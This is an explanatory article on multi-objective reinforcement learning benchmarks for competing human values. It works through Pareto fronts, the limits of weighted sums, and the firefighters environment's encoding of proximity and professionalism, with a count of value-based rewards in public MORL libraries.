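# Benchmark environments for multi-objective reinforcement learning with competing human values

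## What does it mean to give a simulated environment several human values?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from several rewards, one per objective, instead of a single reward. Engineers use it for problems such as running a reservoir, where generating more electricity can leave less water for farms or raise the risk of flooding. Researchers increasingly apply it to conflicting human values. They need simulated worlds to test their methods, and someone has to decide how to express a value like safety or professionalism as numbers in those worlds.

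### Rewards, returns and the Pareto front

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. For example, the agent might be a robot that carries medicine around a hospital. The state is the positions of the robot and the people near it, the actions are to move or to wait, and the reward might be 10 for a delivery and −1 for every second that passes. Over thousands of runs, the agent adjusts its policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, to collect more reward.

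The multi-objective version changes only the reward. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T$ the probability of each next state given the present state and action, $\mu$ the distribution over starting states, and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. The reward function $\mathbf{R}$ produces a vector of two or more numbers at every step. The return of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted sum of those vectors that it earns on average:

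$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \text{average of } \big(\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward vector of the first step, $\mathbf{r}_2$ that of the second and so on, and the average runs over everything that chance decides, including the starting state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the first one counts as 8.1. (Textbooks call this quantity the "value" of a policy, which has nothing to do with human values; "return" avoids the clash.)

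Policies with a single reward can be ranked by their returns, with ties possible. With two rewards, one policy may do better on safety but worse on speed, and the returns alone are not enough to determine which policy is better. The only comparison left is Pareto dominance, where one policy dominates another if its return is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, together with their return vectors.

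Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir illustrate this in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* with the vectors (5,0), (7,2) and (6,3). The vector (7,2) dominates (5,0) because it is higher on both objectives. Neither (7,2) nor (6,3) dominates the other, so the front consists of those two. Their informal wording of the condition is slightly looser than the one above, because it excludes a policy only if another policy does better on every objective. Read literally, that would keep (7,1) on the front alongside (7,2). Their formal definition later in the paper excludes (7,1).

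### Why a weighted sum misses some compromises

Someone eventually has to pick one policy from the front. A common shortcut is scalarisation, which turns the vector of returns into one number. The simplest kind, linear scalarisation, gives each objective a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up the weighted returns. With weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, (7,2) scores $2+5w$ and (6,3) scores $3+3w$. The scores tie at $w = 0.5$. Above that (7,2) scores higher, and below it (6,3) does, so either policy can be selected with suitable weights.

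Three invented policies for the hospital robot have these returns for punctuality and safety: A = (10,0), B = (4,4) and C = (0,10). All three are Pareto-optimal, but only B serves both aims.

| Policy | Return | Score at $w=0.2$ | Score at $w=0.5$ | Score at $w=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10,0) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| B | (4,4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0,10) | 8 | 5 | 2 |

No weights put B first, because B always scores 4 and the better of A and C always scores at least 5. On a graph, B lies below the straight line from A to C, where the front curves inward. That line passes through (5,5), whose weighted score is the average of the scores of A and C, so at least one of them always does as well as (5,5), which beats B. If B were at (6,6) instead, it would score highest for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Linear scalarisation can find only the points that some set of weights ranks first, which make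 up the convex part of the front.

The loss matters because many people would ask for B. Someone who judges a policy by the aim it serves worse gives B a 4 and the other two policies a 0.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) demonstrates the problem in an environment with a known front. The study ran a standard learning algorithm with 11 weight settings under each of two formulas, linear and Chebyshev. The Chebyshev formula scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can in theory find solutions in non-convex areas of the front. The linear version missed solutions in those areas. The Chebyshev version was not a reliable fix, because both versions lost some solutions that they had already found during training. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps whole sets of return vectors instead of combining them into a single score, found most of the front. *Preference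 Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between theory and practice for another non-linear formula, a smooth approximation of the maximum. This formula should be able to recover concave regions, but one attempted fix made the training signal too noisy to control.

Tossing a fair coin before each run, then following A on heads and C on tails, gets round the dent without a new formula. The average return is (5,5), which dominates B. Hayes and colleagues point out that random mixtures of this kind, using only policies from the convex part, are enough to build a complete front. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) likewise concluded that computing the full Pareto front is often unnecessary. The coin works if people care about the average over many runs. But when each run matters, as it does for a patient who gets one course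 of treatment, the coin always gives (10,0) or (0,10) rather than a compromise. Judging each run separately often seems right for moral values, since a hospital would not accept that a robot balances safety with punctuality if it ignores safety every other day.

### From objectives to human values

The mathematics so far is the same whatever the rewards measure. An objective can be anything with its own reward, such as travel time, energy use or the torque that a clutch loses as it engages. A human value, such as safety or professionalism, is something that people hold to be worth promoting, and no instrument measures it directly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an autonomous taxi that should balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Energy use can be measured in kilowatt-hours, but a designer who wants a safety reward must first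 decide whether a near miss counts, and how much hard braking is as bad as one collision. How well the reward represents safety depends on those decisions.

The literature on values in MORL therefore distinguishes between a grounding, which defines what each value means in a given environment, and a value system, which sets how much each value matters to a given person or group.

The basic tool for a grounding is an alignment function. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define it on single steps. For a state $s$, an action $a$, the next state $s'$ and a value $v$,

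$$\text{align}(s, a, s', v) \in [-1, 1]$$

where a positive number means that the action promotes the value, a negative number that it demotes it, and zero that it makes no difference. If the hospital robot rolls into a patient's room without waiting for an answer, a designer might score the step −0.6 for privacy and +0.3 for punctuality. For a whole path of steps they take the discounted sum and multiply it by $1-\gamma$, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. (An agent that scores 0.5 at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, has a discounted sum of 5 and a path alignment of 0.5.) They then prove that an environment with one alignment function per value, used as the rewards, is a MOMDP, provided that the next state depends only on the present state and action. So any algorithm that computes Pareto fronts will also compute the policies on which no other policy improves for one value without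 a loss for another. Their demonstration is a simulated fire in which a firefighter must balance professionalism with proximity, meaning closeness to the community.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from comparisons instead of scores. Given two trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ (sequences of states and actions), people can say which is more aligned with a value $v$, and an alignment function $\mathcal{A}_{v}$ is any function that puts the trajectories in the same order:

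$$\tau \preccurlyeq_{v} \tau' \iff \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau) \le \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau')$$

The grounding of $m$ values is the list of their alignment functions. A reward vector implements it when the rewards along a trajectory add up to the alignment scores:

$$G_V(\tau) = \big(\mathcal{A}_{v_1}(\tau), \dots, \mathcal{A}_{v_m}(\tau)\big) = \sum_{i} \mathbf{R}(s_i, a_i)$$

The value system of person $j$ is then a set of positive weights $w_j^{v_1}, \dots, w_j^{v_m}$ that sum to 1, and the person ranks trajectories by

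$$\mathcal{A}_{W_j}(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_j^{v_k}\, \mathcal{A}_{v_k}(\tau)$$

Suppose one of the robot's rounds scores 2 for privacy and 5 for punctuality, and another scores 4 for privacy and 1 for punctuality. A nurse who gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and punctuality a weight of 0.3 prefers the more private round, which has a weighted total of 3.1, compared with 2.9 for the more punctual one. A manager who reverses the weights prefers the more punctual round, by 4.1 to 1.9. The nurse and the manager choose differently even though they agree on every fact about the two rounds, including how private each was.

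Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on what values mean, citing medicine as a field where they do, but differ widely in how much they care about each value, as the World Values Survey documents. Under these assumptions, developers can code the shared meaning of each value, called its grounding, into an environment once and take the weights from outside. The assumption of agreement is the more fragile of the two. Two people may both put privacy first but disagree about whether a knock on the door is enough, and no choice of weights can resolve that. The paper does allow individual groundings to differ, and it defines a coherence score that falls as more people rank pairs of trajectories differently from the shared grounding. The linear form of the value system is also a limitation, because with deterministic policies, no weights lead to a compromise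 in a concave part of the Pareto front, even if it is the one a person prefers.

### Why not fix one reward in advance?

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) make the best-known argument against choosing weights for the values and training an ordinary agent on the weighted sum. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, they looked at the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems and found that all of them require decisions to take several potentially conflicting factors into account. They argue that if alignment has this structure, the agent's goals should have it too. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same point to rewards, arguing that a vector with one entry per aspect of alignment may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single number.

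Hayes and colleagues add practical reasons for keeping rewards separate. Designers who tune a single reward usually adjust it until the agent behaves acceptably and then stop, though that behaviour may be far from the best. Of two studies of the same clutch-control task, the first used one combined reward and got acceptable results, while the later one compared several ways of combining the objectives and found better policies. Tuning also leaves engineers to decide trade-offs that should be decided by a government or a hospital. Finally, a single reward does little to explain an agent's behaviour. If a robot broke a vase, a single reward would show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate rewards could give a reason that people can dispute, such as that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point.

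The main objection to using several rewards is that one well-chosen reward could be enough. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to drive intelligent behaviour in general. They mean a single number, which they say "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that maximising a weighted sum cannot find compromises that lie in a dent (a concave region) of the Pareto front. They also argue that no single number can represent a strict priority, such as ranking any gain in safety, however small, above any gain in speed.

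A rule for choosing from the front can't always serve as the reward, because reinforcement learning gives rewards step by step and adds them up. Suppose the rule scores an agent by its worse-served value, and the agent receives (1,0) on its first step and (0,1) on its second. The total is (1,1), which the rule scores as 1. Applying the rule at each step and adding the results gives 0. An ordinary reward that depends only on the current step therefore can't reproduce the score for the total.

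Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a single reward of that ordinary kind is enough. It is enough if and only if the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects there is a verdict, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing both prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the verdict.
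- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference between them by a factor that depends on that step alone.

Human values can conflict with several of these axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosophical view that virtues such as justice and mercy are incomparable, which would violate completeness. Strict priority for safety violates continuity. Hard limits violate independence, as an invented example shows. A manager wants as much output as possible, provided that the average safety score stays at zero or above. Plan A gives output 1 and safety 0, and plan B gives output 3 and safety −1. The manager chooses A because B breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed half and half with a very cautious plan that has output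 0 and safety 1, the mixture with A gives output 0.5 and safety 0.5, and the mixture with B gives output 1.5 and safety 0. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the manager now prefers the one with B. A defender of the single reward can call that preference irrational, but much safety regulation works this way.

The theorem also implies that if a person's value system is linear, the weighted sum of the reward vector is itself an ordinary reward, so a single number loses nothing for that person. The argument for separate rewards is therefore weaker when the value system is linear and its weights are known and fixed. It is strongest when many people with different weights will use the same system, or when the same people may change their minds. This applies to test environments, because their builders cannot know whose priorities later researchers will want to try.

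### Benchmarks and illustrative environments

A benchmark has a fixed specification, a scoring rule (for example hypervolume, the area or volume that a set of returns covers) and baseline results, and several groups reuse it to compare methods. An environment with one reward per named value may instead be illustrative, meaning that it was built to demonstrate one paper's method, with no provision for comparison by others.

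*GraphAllocBench* (2026) is built for comparison. It is a set of numbered problems, some of which isolate particular difficulties. Problems 1c and 3b have non-convex Pareto fronts, 2c has an objective that is rarely rewarded, and 2b has local optima that can trap an agent. A group with a new algorithm can run it on problem 2b and compare the result with the published one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, by contrast, call their firefighting scenario a "toy problem" and use it to show that their procedure for designing protocols works from start to finish. That is a reasonable use, but if another group changes a reward or the length of a run, its results will no longer be comparable with the original ones. An illustrative environment can still become a benchmark if someone freezes its rules and publishes baseline scores, and if other groups adopt it.

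## How does the firefighters environment encode proximity and professionalism?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues created the firefighting scenario because they found no MORL benchmark with several values. One firefighter arrives at a burning building with four people inside and has to decide in what order to prepare, fight the fire and bring people out. The environment is small enough to check by hand, which is worth doing because the printed rules and results do not quite match.

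### The building and the firefighter

A state consists of five variables:

- fire intensity $f$: None, Low, Moderate, High or Severe
- occupancy $o$: from 0 to 4 people still inside
- equipment $e$: ready or not ready
- visibility $v$: good or poor
- medical condition $m$: perfect health, slightly injured, moderately injured or incapacitated

That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. A run ends when the firefighter is incapacitated, or when the building is empty and the fire is out. These conditions cover 112 states, leaving 288 in which the firefighter makes a decision. Every run starts with a Moderate fire, four occupants, unready equipment, poor visibility and a firefighter in perfect health.

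The agent can take five actions. "Evacuate occupants" brings one person out. "Contain fire" lowers the fire by one level, and "aggressive fire suppression" lowers it by two. "Coordinate with other agencies" makes the equipment ready, and "assess and plan" makes visibility good.

Two of the actions, evacuation and aggressive suppression, can lower the firefighter's health by one level. Evacuation does so if the fire is Moderate or worse, visibility is poor and the equipment is not ready. Aggressive suppression is riskier because, in a Moderate or worse fire, either poor visibility or unready equipment is enough to cause the injury. In a Severe fire, both actions also leave the equipment unready.

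Each action has exactly one outcome. The fire never grows by itself, and waiting harms nobody inside. The agent benefits from hurrying only because later scores count for less and because preparation lowers the score for proximity.

### Two values from the fire services

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take values such as proximity, professionalism and teamwork from the Barcelona fire brigade's published values, the Catalan fire brigade's service charter and a New York City Fire Department recruitment page. They define professionalism as agreement with the organisation's rules and principles of action, and proximity as knowledge and understanding of the society and the territory, and of how the incident affects them.

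Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, add that they chose proximity and professionalism in consultation with members of the Catalan Fire Brigade, because the two often conflict in real operations. The Catalan brigade's rules put firefighters' safety first, so professionalism favours preparation and careful tactics. Proximity favours speed, because a burnt-out building does lasting damage to a neighbourhood. A firefighter who enters without preparation may break protocol but still be the only chance for the people inside. The balance differs between services. According to Osman and colleagues, many fire services in Ecuador traditionally emphasise self-sacrifice and encourage firefighters to go beyond their limits.

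The alignment functions turn this into numbers. In the table, $f$ and $v$ stand for the numerical codes of fire intensity and visibility.

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Both score −1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | max(0, 1 − 0.2*f* − 0.1*v*) | 1 | nobody is left inside |
| Contain fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | there is no fire |
| Aggressive fire suppression | 0.6, or 0.3 if equipment is not ready | 0.5 | there is no fire |
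| Coordinate with other agencies | 0.5 | −0.1 | equipment is already ready |
| Assess and plan | 1 | −0.5 | visibility is already good |

Any step that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 for both values, whatever the action.

Proximity and professionalism overlap more than the description suggests. Both penalize wasted effort and incapacitation, and they have opposite signs only for the two preparatory actions. Evacuation never scores below zero for professionalism while someone is inside, even in a Severe fire, and the formula does not include equipment. A firefighter who enters a Moderate fire unprepared therefore still earns a positive professionalism score, although Osman and colleagues give this same case as a breach of professionalism. The model does make entering unprepared less attractive than waiting until the fire is out.

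Osman and colleagues say that the alignment functions score an action by how well it fits the organisation's expectations in its context, not by its outcome. An injury short of incapacitation therefore doesn't lower the score for either value, even though professionalism is supposed to protect firefighters.

Osman and colleagues explain that no data on value alignment in firefighting exist and that they relied on specialists to formalise the values. Neither paper shows why containing a fire should earn 0.8 rather than 0.7. These numbers are judgements, though they are a reasonable starting point for a demonstration.

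### Why a protocol can be treated as a policy

Fire services write protocols, which forbid some actions in some situations and require others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues represent a protocol as a function $\pi$ that gives each action in each state a number between 0 and 1. Zero means the action is forbidden, 1 means it is obligatory, and a number in between means the protocol permits the action and recommends it to that degree. If that number is also the probability that a person following the protocol takes the action, the protocol has the form of a policy in the machine-learning sense.

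The alignment of a protocol with a value is then the average alignment of the paths it produces. Writing $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ for the return on value $v_i$ from starting state $s$, the paper proves that

$$\text{align}_{\gamma}(\pi, s, v_i) = \sum_{p} P(p \mid \pi)\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\text{align}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, v_i) = (1-\gamma)\,V_i^{\pi}(s)$$

The outer sum runs over all paths $p$ that start at $s$, each weighted by its probability under the protocol. Moving the constant $1-\gamma$ outside the average completes the proof, because what remains is the definition of the return. This constant is positive and the same for every protocol and every value, so it doesn't change which of two protocols does better on professionalism or on proximity. A protocol is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when the corresponding policy is.

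A fire service can compute the Pareto front with an existing MORL algorithm. Its officers then choose a pair of alignment scores from the front, and the algorithm recovers the protocol that produces them. The service can also use the alignment formula to score a protocol it already has or the behaviour of a single trainee.

The theorem requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 1$ the factor $1-\gamma$ is zero, so for finite paths the paper uses the plain average over the steps instead. Averages and totals can rank paths differently. A path with a single step that scores 1 has an average and a total of 1. Adding a second step that scores 0.8 lowers the average to 0.9 but raises the total to 1.8. This difference matters for one of the later versions, which sets $\gamma = 1$ and uses totals.

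### A cautious protocol, step by step

The paper's worked example is a protocol with three rules: assess first, contain the fire completely before rescuing anyone, and evacuate once the fire is out. Following it from the starting state takes eight steps, which the paper scores with $\gamma = 0.7$.

| Steps | Action | Sum of discount factors | Professionalism per step | Proximity per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
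| 1 | Assess and plan | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2–4 | Contain fire | 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 = 1.533 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5–8 | Evacuate occupants | 0.240 + 0.168 + 0.118 + 0.082 = 0.608 | 0.9 | 1 |

Multiplying and adding gives the returns, and the factor $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ turns them into alignments:

$$\text{professionalism: } 0.3 \times (1 + 0.8 \times 1.533 + 0.9 \times 0.608) = 0.3 \times 2.77 = 0.83$$

$$\text{proximity: } 0.3 \times (-0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.533 + 1 \times 0.608) = 0.3 \times 0.41 = 0.12$$

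Proximity is only 0.12 on a scale that runs up to 1, even though everyone gets out, the fire is out and the firefighter is unhurt. This is mostly due to the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.7$, the first action carries 30% of the total weight and the first three carry about 66%, while the four rescues, which come last, share 18%. A low $\gamma$ is one way to express urgency, but it is a severe one because the first action counts for more than all the rescues combined.

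### The protocol with the most proximity

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed the whole Pareto front with Pareto multi-objective value iteration, an algorithm that finds the undominated return vectors for every state by repeating a one-step lookahead until the vectors stop changing. They then imagined a decision-maker who picks the protocol with the most proximity. That protocol scores 0.48 for professionalism and 0.74 for proximity, compared with 0.83 and 0.12 for the cautious protocol.

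The algorithm stores return vectors rather than actions, so a second procedure recovers the protocol. For each possible action, it adds the immediate reward to 0.7 times each vector stored for the next state and measures the distance from the closest result to the chosen vector. This distance is zero for the right action. At the starting state, the distances were 0 for evacuating, 0.21 for aggressive suppression, 0.6 for containing, 0.69 for coordinating and 1.06 for assessing. The protocol therefore starts by evacuating, which leads to a state with a Moderate fire, poor visibility and unready equipment.

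The paper prints only this first action, but one sequence fits both scores: evacuate twice, contain, evacuate twice, contain again, and finish with aggressive suppression. If the fire starts at 3, as in the cautious example, the sums are

$$\text{proximity: } 0.3 \times (1 + 0.7 + 0.098 + 0.343 + 0.240 + 0.034 + 0.059) = 0.74$$

$$\text{professionalism: } 0.3 \times (0.4 + 0.28 + 0.392 + 0.206 + 0.144 + 0.134 + 0.035) = 0.48$$

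The sequence fairly represents a risk-taking rescue. The first two evacuations each injure the firefighter, and a third evacuation in the same conditions would end the run. The firefighter therefore lowers the fire by one level, which makes the building safe enough to enter, and then brings out the other two people. As with the cautious protocol, four people are saved and the fire is out at the end, but the work is done in a different order and the firefighter suffers two injuries that neither value accounts for.

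After the last rescue, the fire is at 2, and a single aggressive suppression would put it out. The protocol instead contains the fire first and then suppresses it. Each firefighting step earns proximity, so the two steps add 0.092 to the return, compared with 0.084 for one. An algorithm that maximises proximity will take the unnecessary extra step because the scores reward firefighting actions but not the fire being out.

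### Where the specification disagrees with itself

The fire has five levels, from None to Severe. If None is 0, a Moderate fire is at level 2, and two rounds of containing should put it out. The worked example takes three rounds, and the text describes the fire as falling "from 3 to 0". With two rounds, the cautious protocol would score about 0.82 for professionalism and 0.18 for proximity, instead of 0.83 and 0.12.

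The computed front also fits a fire that starts at 3, so the discrepancy extends beyond one example. Under the printed rules, a fire that starts at 2 gives a maximum proximity of 0.74, as published, but with a professionalism of 0.58 instead of the published 0.48. A start at 3 also reproduces all four non-zero mismatches above. The published results therefore almost certainly describe a fire that starts at 3, which is High in the list of levels.

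The professionalism formula for evacuation, 1 − 0.2*f* − 0.1*v*, penalises good visibility, although the paper explains that poor visibility should lower the score. In the worked example, the firefighter has assessed the scene, the fire is out, and each evacuation scores 0.9. The 0.1 deduction can only come from $v = 1$, so good visibility is coded as 1. The formula would match the explanation if poor visibility were coded as 1 instead. Osman and colleagues describe the intended behaviour in words, with a full +1 when there is no fire and knowledge of the situation is good.

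The term is small, but it weakens the conflict that the environment is supposed to show. Under the printed formula, a firefighter who skips the assessment, contains the fire three times and then evacuates everyone scores 0.79 for professionalism and 0.39 for proximity. Skipping the assessment lowers professionalism by less than 0.05 and triples proximity. With the sign reversed, the careful protocol would score 0.85 for professionalism and the hasty one 0.76, a difference of 0.09, which is about twice as large.

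If the fire starts at 3, the printed rules allow a protocol with slightly more proximity than the reported maximum. The firefighter evacuates one person, suppresses the fire aggressively, evacuates the other three and suppresses the fire again. This protocol scores 0.46 for professionalism and 0.75 for proximity, and leaves the firefighter moderately injured but able to work. The published front doesn't include it, which suggests that the program used for the results had a harsher injury rule. One guess that fits the reported numbers is that aggressive suppression reduced health by two levels when both visibility and equipment were lacking, which would incapacitate the firefighter on the second step.

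None of this affects the theorem, and the example still shows how the procedure works. But two careful programmers rebuilding the environment from the text could start the fire at different levels and give visibility opposite signs, so their fronts would differ even if they used the same algorithm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published their code, which is a better guide than the text for anyone comparing results with theirs.

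### Fifty protocols or five?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols for the starting state. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who adapted the environment for their work on the value systems of societies, report five policies. The two numbers count different things, so the difference doesn't mean that the adaptation lost nine tenths of the Pareto front.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the weights as an input. They tried 50 equally spaced weight settings, which led to only five distinct points. These five points cover only the convex part of the front and leave out any compromises where it curves inward, while a separate set of 50 points covers the whole front.

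Discounting also accounts for some of the difference. The adaptation uses $\gamma = 1$, so a score counts the same whenever it arrives. Suppose two protocols differ only in their first two steps, where one assesses and then contains and the other does the reverse. Without discounting, both orders earn 1.8 for professionalism and −0.3 for proximity. With $\gamma = 0.7$, assessing first earns 1.56 and −0.36, and containing first earns 1.50 and −0.15, so neither order dominates the other. Discounting can therefore split one point into several, and a run of about eight steps has many possible orders.

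The adaptation also changed the rewards, raising the proximity reward for aggressive suppression from 0.5 to 0.7. The number 50 makes sense only for deterministic protocols. The paper's definition also allows randomised ones, and mixing two neighbouring points in different proportions would give infinitely many more.

A like-for-like comparison would use one set of rules and one discount factor, compute the full Pareto front, and count the points that rank first under at least one set of weights. Neither paper reports this count.

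### How the environment changed from paper to paper

Four papers describe a firefighters environment with the values of proximity and professionalism, but the rules and the meanings of the two values differ between papers.

Osman and colleagues kept the 400 states and renamed two actions, changing coordinating with other agencies to "prepare equipment" and assessing to "update knowledge". Their purpose is to train people, who would play through the simulated fire, receive a score for each value and see Pareto-optimal alternatives to their choices. A trainee might be told, for example, that entering at once showed commitment to the victims but put the crew at risk. They implemented the framework and simulated firefighters' actions, but had not yet tried it in real training.

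Their injury rule is much stricter. A firefighter loses one level of health during an evacuation if knowledge is poor or equipment is not ready, and loses another level if the fire is Moderate or worse. Read literally, the rule takes away two levels for an evacuation in the starting state, and a second evacuation incapacitates the firefighter. The rescue that scored highest for proximity in the original would therefore fail on its second step. The scenario's introduction also mentions a fire that develops at random, but the listed rules do not include this.

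*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses the environment to test whether a program can work out what the values mean and how much an agent cares about each. The paper's text gives 1,200 states, seven actions and six state features, but its table lists five actions and five features, which allow only 400 combinations of values. A sixth feature with three possible values would bring the total to 1,200.

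The version for societies again has 400 states and five actions, and its supplement lists the full rules in tables. The old problems remain. Updating knowledge sets the knowledge variable to 1, and the professionalism of an evacuation is still 1 minus 0.2 times the fire level minus 0.1 times knowledge, so knowing more about the building lowers the score. Injuries require a fire level of at least 3, and equipment fails only at level 5. If the five fire levels run from 0 to 4, equipment can never fail. Numbering them from 1 to 5 doesn't work either, because other rules test for a fire level of 0. Six levels would satisfy every rule but would give 480 states instead of 400.

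| Version | Size given | Meaning of proximity | How a run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues | 400 states, 5 actions | Understanding the society and territory and the effect of the incident on them | Building empty and fire out, or firefighter incapacitated |
| Osman and colleagues | 400 states, 5 actions | The same understanding, with an emphasis on rapid response | As in the original |
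| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, on agents | 1,200 states and 7 actions in the text, 5 actions in the table | Saving as many lives as possible, at all costs | No fixed goal states; 50 actions |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, on societies | 400 states, 5 actions | Saving lives at all costs | After 50 steps at most; efficient runs take about 10 |

The version for societies sets $\gamma = 1$, which removes discounting. In the original, a rescue on the first step is worth about twelve times as much as one on the eighth. Without discounting, they are worth the same, and the only penalty for delay is the small negative score for preparing. With the original scores, the cautious protocol would then total 4.1 for proximity and the risk-taking one 4.9, compared with 0.12 and 0.74 under discounting. This removes most of the conflict over speed, which was the main reason proximity and professionalism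 clashed.

The new definition of proximity arguably describes the rewards better than the old one did. None of the five state variables records anything about the neighbourhood, the territory or what the community stands to lose, and the proximity function has always given its highest score to carrying people out. The 2026 papers can therefore be read as redescribing what the function already rewarded. The phrase "at all costs" is still slightly too strong, since a step that incapacitates the firefighter scores −1 for proximity as well.

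The renaming still matters when researchers ask people for their priorities. A fire officer might give proximity a weight of 0.6 when it means understanding the community, but a very different weight when it means saving lives at all costs. A brigade that puts its firefighters' safety first might reject the second value. Weights collected under one definition therefore do not carry over to the other, even where the states, actions and value name are the same.

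## How few such benchmarks are there, and why?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claim in a single clause that MORL lacks benchmarks with several values. They cite no survey for this, and their twelve references do not include MO-Gymnasium, a public library of MORL environments released in 2023. The claim is fairly easy to check, because several groups have published lists of the environments that MORL researchers use.

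### Counting values in the MORL libraries

For this count, an objective is a human value if the environment's builders present it as one, under a name such as safety, fairness or professionalism. Quantities that the simulator can measure directly, such as speed, fuel or coins collected, are excluded, even if a reader could interpret them as reflecting a human value.

*A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Felten, Alegre and colleagues, introduced MO-Gymnasium as a collection of over 20 environments with a common programming interface. It describes 16 environments and five variants, such as a lunar lander with continuous controls. The 16 environments have 53 rewards in total.

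| Environment | Number of rewards | What the agent gains or loses by |
|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure | 2 | treasure, time |
| Resource gathering | 3 | gold, gems, being killed by an enemy |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | time, bottles delivered, bottles dropped |
| Fishwood | 2 | fish, wood |
| Four room | 3 | three kinds of item |
| Fruit tree | 6 | protein, carbohydrates, fats, vitamins, minerals, water |
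| Mountain car | 3 | time, reversing, driving forward |
| Minecart | 3 | two kinds of ore, fuel |
| Lunar lander | 4 | landing or crashing, progress towards landing, fuel for the main and side engines |
| Highway (two versions) | 3 each | speed, keeping to the right-hand lane, crashing |
| Water reservoir | 4 | flooding upstream and downstream, shortages of water and electricity |
| Reacher | 4 | distance from each of four targets |
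| Hopper | 3 | speed, height, energy |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | speed, energy |
| Super Mario | 5 | distance, time, death, coins, enemies killed |

None of the 53 rewards is a human value under the rule. Seven would qualify under a looser rule that included any penalty for harm to someone or something other than the agent: the penalties for dropped bottles, for crashes in both versions of the highway, and for the reservoir's two kinds of flood and two kinds of shortage. Including penalties for the agent's own destruction would add three more.

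Breakable bottles comes from AI safety research, and its reward already contains a small moral judgement. The penalty applies as soon as any bottle is on the floor, so dropping a second one adds no further penalty.

The reservoir is harder to dismiss. Its operator can hold water back, which raises the risk of a flood upstream, or release it and risk a shortage later. Someone could rename the flood reward "public safety" and the water reward "livelihoods" without changing how either is calculated, and MO-Gymnasium would then have an environment with two human values. The new names would overstate what the rewards measure, since "public safety" would still cover only water above a threshold. But the firefighters environment has a similar weakness, since the meaning of proximity could change there while carrying people out still scored highest. So the count of zero mostly reflects what library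 designers have tried to represent, and it doesn't rule out that some physical reward could stand in for a value.

In 2021, Hayes and colleagues tabulated 20 frequently used benchmarks. Four are versions of Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades the worth of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Seven are simulated robots that run, hop, walk or swim, and the remaining nine include mountain car, minecart and resource gathering. The table gives the number of objectives for each environment but doesn't name them. None of the environments' names suggests a human value, and where the later libraries describe the same environments, the objectives are things like treasure, ore, speed and energy.

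In *MOMALAND*, Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) present a library of multi-objective environments with several agents, a counterpart to the single-agent environments in MO-Gymnasium. They motivate it with power grids, traffic systems and tax policy, where many people have a stake and care about different aspects of the outcome. Of the 13 environments they list, only route choice, in which each driver chooses roads to save both time and money, is close to those examples. Four are board games or puzzles, and in others agents gather coloured items, mine several kinds of gem, or stay close to a target without colliding.

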